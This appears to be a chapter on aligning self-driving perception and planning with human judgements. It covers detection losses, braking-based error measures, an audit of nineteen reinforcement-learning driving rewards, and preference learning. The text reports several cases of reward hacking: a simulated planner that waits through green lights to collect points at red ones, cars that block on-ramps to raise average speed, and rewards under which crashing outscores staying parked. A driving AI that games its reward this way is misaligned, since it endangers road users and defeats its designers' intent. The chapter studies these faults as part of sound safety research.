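A detector's score can keep improving with little benefit to driving. Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes through the data, and its nuScenes score tended to rise until the end. But PKL and their own measure hardly improved after the seventh pass. More than half of the training improved accuracy in ways that made little difference to the plan, which is a good argument for changing the loss as well as the test.

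Liao and colleagues did this by altering how the loss measures overlap. Detectors often train on intersection over union, the area that the predicted box P and the true box G share, divided by the total area they cover. It gives the same result whether P is too near or too far. The ego-centric version gives more weight to the parts of the true box that are nearer to the car:

EC-IoU = W(P∩G) / [W(G) + A(P) − A(P∩G)]

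A is ordinary area. W is weighted area, in which each point of the true box has the weight (ρ₀/ρ)^α. Here ρ is the distance from the car to the point, ρ₀ is the distance from the car to the centre of the true box, and α sets how strongly the weight depends on distance. When α is 0, the formula gives ordinary overlap.

For example, a truck 4 metres long, treated as a line, has its centre 10 metres ahead of the car. The ordinary overlap is 0.6 whether the detector places the truck 1 metre too near or 1 metre too far. With α at 2, the overlap is 0.66 if the box is too near and 0.54 if it is too far. With α at 4, the figures are 0.72 and 0.47. Training therefore pushes the detector to err by placing objects too near the car rather than too far away.

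Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned two camera-based detectors, giving them a little more training with the new loss after their main training. One detector's combined safety score was 65.4, compared with 64.2 after the same amount of extra training on the original loss. The other's was 64.8, compared with 64.1. Average precision was also slightly higher with the new loss.

The results were more striking in SparseDrive, a system that trains detection, prediction and planning together. With α set to 4, adding the new term to the detection loss alone reduced the collision rate from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. The nuScenes score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, so a detector that was slightly worse by the standard score led to safer plans. However, collisions were already rare, and the test used recorded scenes, in which other road users cannot react to the car.

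The formula does not solve the problem of the two missed cars. It weights the near side of an object against its far side, but hardly distinguishes one object from another. With α at 2, a box placed 1 metre too far away has an overlap of 0.54 for the truck at 10 metres and 0.59 for a truck at 50 metres. The formula also affects only the position and size of boxes, so it has no direct effect when the detector produces no box for an object. To make a car braking ahead count for more than one parked in the distance, designers need a separate weight for each object, like the one for crossing trucks in the earlier example.

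The loss now includes one human judgement, that overestimating the distance to an obstacle is worse than underestimating it. Otherwise, the new term is a better proxy for collision risk. At equal distances, it is the same for a cyclist, a lorry or a traffic cone, whether in front of the car or behind it. Liao and colleagues name time to collision, road layout and intent as possible additions.

Some of these additions would still leave out the cyclist's concerns. *Time to collision* is the time until two road users collide if they keep their current speeds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such measures treat only colliding road users as critical. A car that passes a cyclist at 30 centimetres is never on a collision course with them, so these measures would not count the pass as critical. *EPSM* (2025),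 a safety measure for the whole sensing stage, comes closer to how people think about harm by adding a severity score that depends on the type of object.

### The braking that an error causes

People dislike needless braking as well as collisions. A car brakes needlessly when its detector reports an object that isn't there, while a missed object may lead to a collision or force the car to brake hard later. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of these two errors separately, in physical units.

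If the object keeps a constant speed, the braking that the car needs to avoid hitting it is:

a = (Δv)² / (2·[R − Δv·t])

R is the distance to the object, Δv is how much faster the car is moving, and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second and misses a vehicle 10 metres ahead that has slowed to 6 metres per second. The formula gives a required braking of 4.2 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as critical. A parked car 50 metres ahead in the same lane would require 2.1 m/s². For each missed object, they record the highest value reached while the detector misses it. For a phantom, they calculate the total speed lost by multiplying the average braking by the time the phantom lasts. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds gave a total of 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h, although it never required hard braking. A third measure gives the sideways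 acceleration needed to steer clear of an object.

Across the detectors and data they tested, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds for concern. On nuScenes, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, would have caused a total of 4,723 m/s of needless slowing for phantom cars, compared with 60,242 m/s for the lidar-based AB3DMOT. But BEVFusion missed more real cars, and its total for missed cars was 9,766 m/s², compared with 7,550 m/s² for AB3DMOT. Part of the difference may be due to using the same confidence threshold for every detector, which does not suit them all equally.

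A designer still has to decide how much needless slowing is acceptable to avoid missing one more car. Keeping the two totals separate at least makes that choice visible, whereas average precision hides it in a single number.

The method handles cars in other lanes poorly because it has no map and counts any object that the automated car could physically meet within five seconds. About 90 per cent of the missed cars with critical braking values on nuScenes were outside the automated car's path, and the typical one was more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for certifying safety. They have not used the measures as a training loss. The measures cover two human concerns about braking but leave out the law and how safe other people feel.

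### Training a detector on a reward

A loss usually has to change smoothly with the detector's output, which rules out many things designers might want to include. Reinforcement learning removes this restriction. In *Reward Finetuning for Faster and More Accurate Unsupervised Object Discovery*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a technique for training language models with human ratings and adapted it to lidar detection. They train the detector without human-drawn boxes and replace the ratings with simple rules intended to mimic human feedback.

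The rules depend on repeated drives past the same place. Lidar points that appear on every drive probably belong to the road or a building, and those that appear only sometimes probably belong to a road user. The reward for a box is:

R = shape + alignment + 0.001·(mobile points − background points)

The shape score is high if the box is the typical size of a car, truck, cyclist or pedestrian. The alignment score is high if the mobile points lie near the sides of the box, where lidar beams hit a solid object. Implausible boxes, such as those floating in the air, receive 0.

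In each round, the detector proposes boxes and the program makes up to 200 randomly shifted copies. It scores them all, keeps the best ones that do not overlap, and uses them as the correct answers for the next training step. This raised average precision on a public Lyft data set from 23.9 to 45.3. The same type of detector reached 60.4 when it trained on human-drawn boxes from that data set. Without the random shifts, the detector learned only from its own mistakes, and its average precision fell to zero.

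Despite the comparison with human feedback, no person rated anything. *DriveDPO* (2025) accurately describes the reward as a hand-designed proxy for such feedback. The reward contains people's knowledge of what cars and cyclists look like to a lidar, but no reason to drive one way or another, and it has no term for whether an object is in the car's path.

For a similar purpose, *On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a lidar detector for the overlap between its boxes and human-drawn ones, averaged over the classes of object. Averaging by class gives bicycles as much influence as cars even if bicycles are much rarer, which may help cyclists. But within a class, the reward does not distinguish a distant parked car from one braking ahead.

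The technique is more promising than the rewards researchers have used with it so far. Because the program only has to rank boxes, designers with labelled data could score each box by the braking it would cause, or by the loss of utility to a planner that accounts for the law and comfort. They could also reward detection and planning together, as *AutoDrive-P³* (2026) does.

### Asking people what matters

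Designers can also get the weights from people, who have preferences about the shape of a box that standard scores omit. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 70 people and found that they often preferred one of two boxes with the same overlap score. According to *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024), people choose a box that is too large over one that is too small about 70 per cent of the time, while detectors produce both about equally often. A large box gives a cyclist extra room, but these surveys were about images in general and do not show whether people would want the same from a car on a narrow road.

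Asking people about driving gets closer to their reasons. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023) showed short traffic videos to 188 people who reported having a US driving licence, and asked them to mark the objects they would watch out for if they had to take over the car and drive it safely. At least five people marked each video, to reduce the effect of individual habits.

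Such marks could supply the weights in a detector's loss. If an object's weight is 1 plus nine times the share of people who marked it, a braking car that everyone marked has a weight of 10, and a distant parked car that nobody marked has a weight of 1. This would integrate a human judgement into the loss and distinguish the two missed cars without a planner. The weights would also have the same limits as the question. The instructions asked only about safety and mentioned only vehicles and pedestrians, so a cyclist might receive no extra weight.

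What drivers need to watch depends on where they are going. A pedestrian on the crossing to the right matters more to a driver who intends to turn right than to one going straight. Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019), in *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, gave their model the planned path along with the video, and its estimates of importance improved most for turns. *On-Road Object Importance Estimation* (2024) describes a model with separate parts for the driver's intention and for traffic rules.

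These models rank objects, but training a detector with importance weights in its loss would not automatically give it the same ability. The weights would make it better at finding the objects that mattered on the routes in its training data, but without the route as an input, it would produce the same boxes whether or not the driver meant to turn. To satisfy the tracking condition for the driver's intention, the designers would have to supply the route to the detector or to a later component that decides which detections deserve attention.

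## An audit of nineteen reward functions for learned driving

After a detector finds the cyclist, the planner decides how to respond. If the planner learns by reinforcement learning, its reward covers the whole drive, so designers can write reasons for driving one way or another into it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards that researchers had written by hand and found faults in nearly all of them.

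### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Four of the five authors worked at Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers. They gathered all the papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals. They found 13, and added six from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They picked ten of the 19 arbitrarily for closer study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discount factor γ, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive, so they wrote to the other nine teams for the missing details.

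They then developed eight checks. Failing one of the top four in the table means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the bottom four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a way of driving, not for its outcome | 13 of 19 rewards, arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | Driving scores better than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
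| Loopholes | The trained car earns points by behaving badly | One subtle case |
| Missing outcomes | No term for something people care about, such as comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms cover the same damage, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the car trains well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
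| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 |

The audit covers research papers, mostly about simulated cars, so it does not show what manufacturers use. The field has also grown. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use just one simulator, the popular open-source CARLA.

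### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues checked how the reward functions rank outcomes by comparing two drives. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They presumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the car to stay parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision seems to be impossible in the tenth paper's simulation. Seven of the nine gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher score.

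One of the seven came with the CARLA simulator in 2017. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It subtracted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely and 2 points for being entirely in the wrong lane. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane therefore earns 501 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Another of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the safety standards of real roads.

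A planner trained on the CARLA reward can still learn to avoid crashes, because completing the route earns 1,003 points and a crash ends the drive. The fault matters when any driving is dangerous, for example in thick fog, and the planner should not set off.

Penalties for delay can make this worse. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that drives into a stationary obstacle in its path because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for a collision. One of the audited rewards deducted 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision, so if the obstacle doesn't move, waiting much longer than 10 seconds loses more points than crashing.

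The comparison ignores discounting, although in nearly all the papers the planners were trained with a discount factor γ below 1. At a typical value of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward half a minute away counts for 5 per cent of its value. The comparison therefore applies to the task as the designers wrote it, and the trained car may behave differently.

### How many kilometres make up for a crash

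The two rewards that ranked the crash below the parked car needed a further check, because a penalty can be large enough to produce this ranking but far too small to make the car safe. Knox and colleagues calculated each reward's indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average. If the car crashes less often than that, driving earns more than staying parked.

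Suppose that a 10 km trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 50 − C, where C is the penalty for crashing. If p is the share of trips that the car completes, driving and parking earn the same when

100·p + (50 − C)·(1 − p) = 0

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100, which is the number of completed trips for each crash. Each completed trip is 10 km long and each crash comes after 5 km, so the distance per crash is

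10·(C − 50)/100 + 5 = C/10 km

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it earns back a crash penalty of C points in C/10 kilometres of driving. With C at 200, a car that crashes every 20 km scores the same as a parked one. If people want no more than one crash per million kilometres, C has to be at least 10 million. If C is below 50, even a car that crashes on every trip outscores a parked one, so there is no indifference point.

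The strictest of the nine rewards belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, whose car averaged about walking pace. The reward deducted 1,000·(v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second, or about 2,300 at that pace. A car that stayed parked lost 120 points by the time limit, while one that completed its trip lost 31, so each completed trip was worth 89 points more than parking, and about 25 trips made up for a crash. Knox and colleagues assumed from the size of the map that a trip was 40 metres long, which means that driving with one crash per 1.02 km would score the same as parking. For the other reward that passed the crash-or-park check, for crossing intersections, they calculated that this would happen at one crash per 110 metres.

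For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States by multiplying that age group's crash rate, the highest of any, by 37 to account for alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager before parking became the better choice. The trip lengths and speeds used in these calculations are partly guesses, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

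Under the 2023 proposal, most of these rewards integrate a human reason because they contain a term for collisions. However, their weights are wrong by a factor of thousands, and a designer who checked only that the formula included safety would have approved them.

### Points for good habits

Thirteen of the 19 rewards used reward shaping, which supplements the points for outcomes with hints about how to drive, usually so that the planner learns faster. Designers deducted points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and, in one paper, having the turn signal on. They gave points for overtaking and for keeping far from other vehicles.

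Most of these habits go with good driving, so shaping is much the same as the correlation route. Its problem is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Attentive drivers usually keep near the middle of the lane, but they move over for a cyclist. A planner that loses points for every moment off-centre learns to move over less. Similarly, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The racing game's designers reported that their cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the cars always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

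Reward terms for real outcomes can conflict with safety too. A term for fuel costs discourages accelerating, even when accelerating would get the car out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that if the weights are right, the planner will accelerate anyway, because avoiding the collision is worth far more than the fuel. By contrast, being in the middle of the lane has no value of its own, so nothing is gained in return for any safety the planner gives up to stay there.

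*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the designers want to shorten everyone's commute, so they reward automated cars for the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps stand still. Average speed rises, but the total commute is longer than with typical human drivers.

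As with the smoothness reward in the cyclist example, the correlation breaks down once the planner drives in ways that people do not. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tries to make training safer by preparing the planner for the worst reward that would still correlate with the proxy. This method has the same gap, because the correlation does not limit what the true reward could be for actions that never occur in the reference driving. Designers who rely on the correlation would have to measure it again on the planner's own drives after every round of training.

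Shaping can also be harmless. Potential-based shaping, the best-known safe method, gives points for moving to a better position and takes the same number away for leaving it. Suppose the car drives 2 metres off-centre for 4 seconds to pass a cyclist. An ordinary penalty of 1 point per metre per second would take away 8 points. Under potential-based shaping, without discounting, the car loses 2 points as it moves out and regains them as it moves back, for a net change of zero. The hint speeds up learning but leaves the best way of driving unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed a guarantee of this kind or separated the hints from the real objective.

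### Loopholes and tuning

A planner exploits a loophole when it earns points in a way the designers did not intend. In a common example, the car drives in circles to collect points for progress and never reaches its destination. Knox and colleagues found no case this blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers noticed such behaviour and changed the reward before publishing.

In a later paper, *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA simulator. Its reward includes points for driving at the appropriate speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car stopped there collects these points at no risk. CARLA's lights are red for a long time and green only briefly. Some of the cars learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached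 a green light, presumably to increase their chance of catching a red.

All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues said they had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This catches obvious loopholes, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one amount of training and one set of roads. The weight on a collision also reflects what made the car learn, and the team may never have asked how much a collision matters to people.

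Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead, using what people would pay for it. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars. If a passenger valued a trip at 2 dollars per kilometre, one death would cancel out the benefit of 5.8 million kilometres. This at least bases the weight on a judgement made in public. Another possibility is to learn the reward from people's ratings. Some preferences are harder to express in money. For example, rewarding each metre of progress gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops passengers halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and his co-authors would much prefer the second.

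### Would a heavy penalty keep the car parked?

Designers have a practical reason for low collision penalties. A planner crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash subtracts 10 million points from its reward, it soon learns to stay still and never gets the practice it needs to become safe.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that designers can start with a planner that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty during training. In the 10 km trip example, driving beats parking as long as the car covers more than C/10 kilometres per crash. For a beginner that crashes every kilometre, C has to stay below 10. Once the car manages 1,000 km between crashes, C can rise to almost 10,000, and eventually to the 10 million that people want. The low penalties are then a temporary form of shaping, and the finished planner is optimized for the real objective.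 If the planner never becomes good enough, it ends up parked, as an unsafe car should.

Some later evidence supports this reply. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) gradually changed a reward's weights while a simulated car learned to follow longer and longer routes. The car completed 99 per cent of its test drives, compared with 72 per cent when it trained with the final weights from the start, although they trained each version only once. They also mention an earlier system, CuRLA, whose designers added a collision penalty partway through training.

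Jaeger and colleagues found that cars can get stuck in place even without the heavy collision penalties that designers fear will cause this. When they trained Roach on larger batches of data, it stopped moving on many routes because the hints about position and orientation still gave a stationary car good scores. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

The harder problem is the amount of driving required. CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues developed to replace Roach, trained on 300 million steps of a tenth of a second each. At its average test speed of 16.4 km/h, that comes to about 137,000 km. A car that crashes once per million kilometres would probably drive that distance without crashing, in which case even a crash penalty of 10 million would have no effect on its training. To train a planner to that level of safety, designers would need far more simulated driving or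 a way to concentrate training on dangerous situations.

### Rewards since the audit

Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same faults. Most of the rewards they reviewed added up their terms, and nine papers left out comfort. The simplest and most common safety term deducted the same amount for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. No reward adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The only validation method they found was the set of eight checks, which they consider impractical to apply by hand to something as complex as driving. They call for automatic validation, and for rulebooks that rank rules by priority so that designers do not have to choose weights.

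Parts of this have begun to appear. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses software to verify properties of a reward, including that gains elsewhere cannot make up for lost safety points. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with people's preferences between drives. It warns that the measure may mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

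The reward for CaRL avoids several of the faults found in the audit. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and it earns fewer points while it is committing an offence such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and deducts 1 point. The designers removed the hints about position and speed, and because only 100 points are available, a car cannot collect more by waiting or going in circles.

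CaRL's reward nevertheless fails the crash-or-park check. A car that crashes halfway along its route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns 0. On a 1 km route, even a car that crashes after 20 metres scores higher than a parked one. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately chose a small penalty so that, early in training, the car would not lose points for starting to drive, and they did not raise it later. In tests, CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach and almost never hit a pedestrian. A reward can fail the check and still produce a car that drives well compared with its rivals, but it gives the car no incentive to stay parked.

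The reward in *CORAL* has more terms, and Saleem and Kim published nearly all its numbers. The table compares its final stage with the two simpler rewards, assuming a straight 125-metre route driven at the target speed, with no traffic lights and no discounting.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CaRL, 2025 | 49 | 0 | 100 |
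| CORAL, 2026 | 439 | 95 | 2,299 |

Once again, the car that crashed scores higher than the parked car. The parked car earns points for being in the right place and facing the right way, but a separate rule ends the drive after 6.5 seconds without movement. Without that rule, it would earn about 1,300 points by the time limit, three times as many as the car that crashed. Which car scores higher thus depends on a detail outside the reward formula, and most of the audited papers left out details of this kind.

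The collision penalty in *CORAL* also stays at 60 points throughout training, while the bonus for arriving grows from 75 points on the shortest routes to 1,300 on a 125-metre route. The penalty therefore shrinks relative to the bonus as the car improves, which is the opposite of what Knox and colleagues recommend. The simulated roads contained no other vehicles or pedestrians, so the car could only hit fixed objects.

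Rewards for staying in the centre are still common. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) deducts points in proportion to the distance from the middle of the lane, and *CORAL* does the same for distance from the planned route. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a *CORAL* car that moves over by a metre loses about 4.6 points per second. A car that does this for two seconds to give a cyclist more room therefore loses more points than one that runs a red light, which loses 8.

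The trained car ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met in tests. Saleem and Kim call this its weakest behaviour, and the reward weights may explain it. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and 20 steps per second, a 10-second wait cuts the discounted value of the arrival bonus by 87 per cent. Near the destination, waiting therefore loses hundreds of points, compared with 8 for driving through. The reward includes a term for obeying traffic lights, but its weight is probably too small to keep the car waiting.

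## Driving models trained on human ratings and preferences

Designers chose the weights in the audited rewards themselves, and most chose badly. A planner can instead learn people's preferences from how they drive, when they take over from an automated car, and how they rate trajectories the car could have driven.

### Recorded driving

*DriveDPO* argues that the usual loss in imitation learning, the distance from the human's trajectory, is a poor measure of danger. If a driver stops 2 metres behind a lorry, a planned trajectory that ends 3 metres short of that point is safe and one that ends 3 metres beyond it hits the lorry, but both have the same loss. The recording also contains only the manoeuvre the driver chose, so it does not show which alternatives the driver would have rejected.

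Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward. Engineers list the terms that the reward may contain, and the method finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A common version assumes that people usually choose the better option:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β·R)

R is the total reward for the trajectory, and a higher β means people choose the best option more consistently. Inverse reward design makes the same assumption about designers.

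In the cyclist example, passing earns 190 points and waiting earns 100 before any penalty for crossing the double line. Suppose the recorded drivers passed 30 times out of 100 and β is 0.1. Odds of 30 to 70 mean that passing was worth ln(30/70)/0.1, or about −8.5 points, relative to waiting, so its value to these drivers was about 92 points. The method therefore infers a penalty of about 98 points, compared with the designers' guess of 50.

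The recordings do not show which reasons account for the 98 points. Drivers may have waited because of the law, out of consideration for the cyclist, or because they could not see far enough ahead. Suppose the engineers also have recordings from similar roads with a dashed line, where crossing is legal, and drivers there passed 60 times out of 100. The same calculation then gives a penalty of about 86 points, so only about 12 of the 98 points come from the solid line. The method can separate two reasons only if the recordings include situations where one applies without the other, and it cannot give weight to a reason the engineers left off the list.

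### Takeovers by the driver

A takeover shows that the driver rejects what the car is doing, which ordinary recordings don't show. But its timing depends on the driver as well as the car. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, put 48 people in a driving simulator and offered them a bonus for arriving at a meeting on time without speeding or crashing. The drivers could switch the automation off, and did so in 34 of 48 automated drives.

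Zhong and colleagues describe the decision as a build-up of distrust:

E(t) = E(t−1) + d·U(t) + noise

U(t) combines how late the car is running with how far its spacing and speed differ from the driver's habits. The driver's distrust E grows at a rate of U multiplied by a personal factor d, and the driver takes over when E reaches a personal threshold. For example, if the car behaves identically with two drivers and d·U adds 0.5 to E every tenth of a second for both, a driver with a threshold of 20 takes over after 4 seconds and one with a threshold of 50 after 10.

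Zhong and colleagues then trained a car-following controller with a reward that penalised U, along with traffic disturbances, collisions and speeding. In simulation, this controller led to over 12 per cent fewer takeovers than the one from the experiment, and over 30 per cent fewer than one modelled on real automated vehicles. But a low takeover rate is another proxy. A driver in a hurry may leave the automation on because it follows the car in front closely, which the people in that car may dislike. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing takeovers limits drivers' freedom and may affect safety.

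Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving While Deployed* that real takeovers are also often late or unnecessary. A model that copies recordings of late takeovers learns to start its corrections as late as the drivers did. The researchers collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36 per cent concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacle avoidance.

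To avoid this, they moved each driver's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and added variations of the car's own plans. A second network learned from recorded driving to score these candidates, treating whatever the car did in the six seconds before a takeover as suspect. When a candidate scored clearly higher than the recorded trajectory in those six seconds, it became the new training target. This happened about a third of the time.

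Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. It succeeded in 81.6 per cent of them, compared with 70.9 per cent for the original model and 75.3 per cent for a model that copied the takeovers directly. In the 49 scenes that involved passing an obstacle in the face of oncoming traffic, the retrained model succeeded in 25, the original in 20 and the copying model in 19.

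Success mainly meant producing a valid trajectory and not hitting anything, so a car could pass even if it missed the driver's turn. The test therefore shows little about navigation, the most common cause of takeovers. The other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

A takeover can also be treated as a preference for the driver's action over the car's. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed a supervisor where a simulated car would be over the next second. When the supervisor stepped in, the program recorded a preference for the supervisor's action over the car's at that moment and at the next four predicted positions, a tenth of a second apart. After 12 minutes of training, the car completed 76 per cent of its test drives, while a car that copied twice as many steps of ordinary human driving completed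 none.

Extending the preference much further ahead made the car drive worse, because a correction that is right now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction, but the takeovers in China show that this is unrealistic. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) allows for late reactions. In one test on simulated roads, its method ranked ahead of learning from the same number of human comparisons between trajectories, but at a simulated intersection the two methods completed similar shares of their drives.

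### Waymo's rated trajectories

Raters can judge trajectories that nobody drove, including dangerous ones. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 20-second driving scenes from Waymo, of kinds that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. For each rated scene, an existing model generates up to 64 trajectories, software narrows these to about a dozen, and a trained rater picks three, at least one of which must be good.

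Each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Crossing the double line to pass the cyclist therefore scores 8. Staying behind also scores 8 if the rater considers it both inefficient and overcautious. Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults, but under the basic rules one unsafe moment loses the same number of points as two minor faults.

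The rater feedback score measures how well a planner's trajectory matches the rated ones:

score = s · 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here s is the rater's score for one of the three trajectories. The error e is the distance from that trajectory divided by a tolerance, taken as the larger of the forward and sideways values. At 40 km/h, the tolerance is 4 metres forwards and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. The program takes the best match among the three trajectories, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

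These tolerances are too wide for passing a cyclist. Suppose a trajectory with a score of 10 passes the cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres at the 3-second mark. A planned trajectory 0.9 metres closer leaves only 0.6 metres and still gets the full 10 points for that moment. The minimum score of 4 also means that a trajectory matching one the rater scored 1 gets the same result as a sensible manoeuvre that was not among the three rated trajectories.

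The rater feedback score is nevertheless more informative than distance from the recorded path. In 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, the two measures agreed only loosely. One entry, Poutine, used the rater feedback score as a training reward and scored 7.99. AutoVLA used distance and scored 7.56. Xu, Lin and colleagues think the reward is the main reason this stage of training helped Poutine more, although the two systems also differed in training data and prompts.

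### Preference optimisation step by step

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of training on comparisons that researchers developed for language models. Engineers start with a planner that has already learned to drive by imitation and keep a frozen copy of it. The planner proposes several trajectories for a scene, and a judge picks a better and a worse one. Training then makes the better one more probable than it was in the frozen copy, relative to the worse one. The loss for a pair is:

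L = −ln σ( β·[ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here, w is the winning trajectory, l is the losing one, π is the probability the planner now gives a trajectory, and π₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Engineers choose β, which has a different meaning from the β in inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose the frozen copy gives passing the cyclist a probability of 0.6, waiting 0.2, and other trajectories the remaining 0.2. The judge prefers waiting. The planner starts identical to the copy, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, waiting has risen to 0.4 and passing has fallen to 0.3. The bracket is now ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, and with β at 1 the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, the value in *DriveDPO*, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training continues to push the planner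 away from the copy.

Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning. DPO needs no separate model, because β·ln(π/π₀) already acts as a reward. With β at 1, this reward is 0.69 for waiting and −0.69 for passing. Under the 2023 proposal, this is the correlation route, because the reward tracks the judge's preferences but has no term for the law or the cyclist that anyone could inspect. The loss also ignores how much better the winner was, so a pair in which the loser hits a cyclist counts the same as one in which the loser brakes a little roughly.

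Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories, it can fall even if both become less likely. If the probability of waiting drops to 0.1 and that of passing to 0.03, the loss is only 0.10, but the planner waits half as often as it did at the start. The other 87 per cent of the probability is now on trajectories that nobody compared. Engineers therefore usually combine the method with imitation. Using a simulated supervisor and a closely related loss, Cai and colleagues trained a car that completed 81 per cent of its drives when it learned from both comparisons and imitation, 42 per cent with imitation alone, and 4 per cent with comparisons alone.

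### Personal driving styles

Imitation tends to average people's different driving styles. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to give a planner a particular style. They used driver takeovers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, sorted into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", to find the kinds of scene in which style matters. From such scenes they built a set of 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, the only style they trained.

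For each scene, the planner generated eight trajectories. A trajectory received a higher reward the closer it was to the recorded aggressive one, and training made trajectories with above-average rewards more likely. Despite the title, the reward contained no ratings, so the method was closer to imitation than to learning from people's judgements.

To test the tuned planner, five professional annotators compared it with the original on 199 clips, without knowing which was which, and chose the trajectory that better matched the aggressive style. They rated the tuned planner at least as good as the original 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a planner that had learned from the same clips by ordinary imitation. Both figures include ties, and the researchers had picked clips on which the original planner departed markedly from the desired style.

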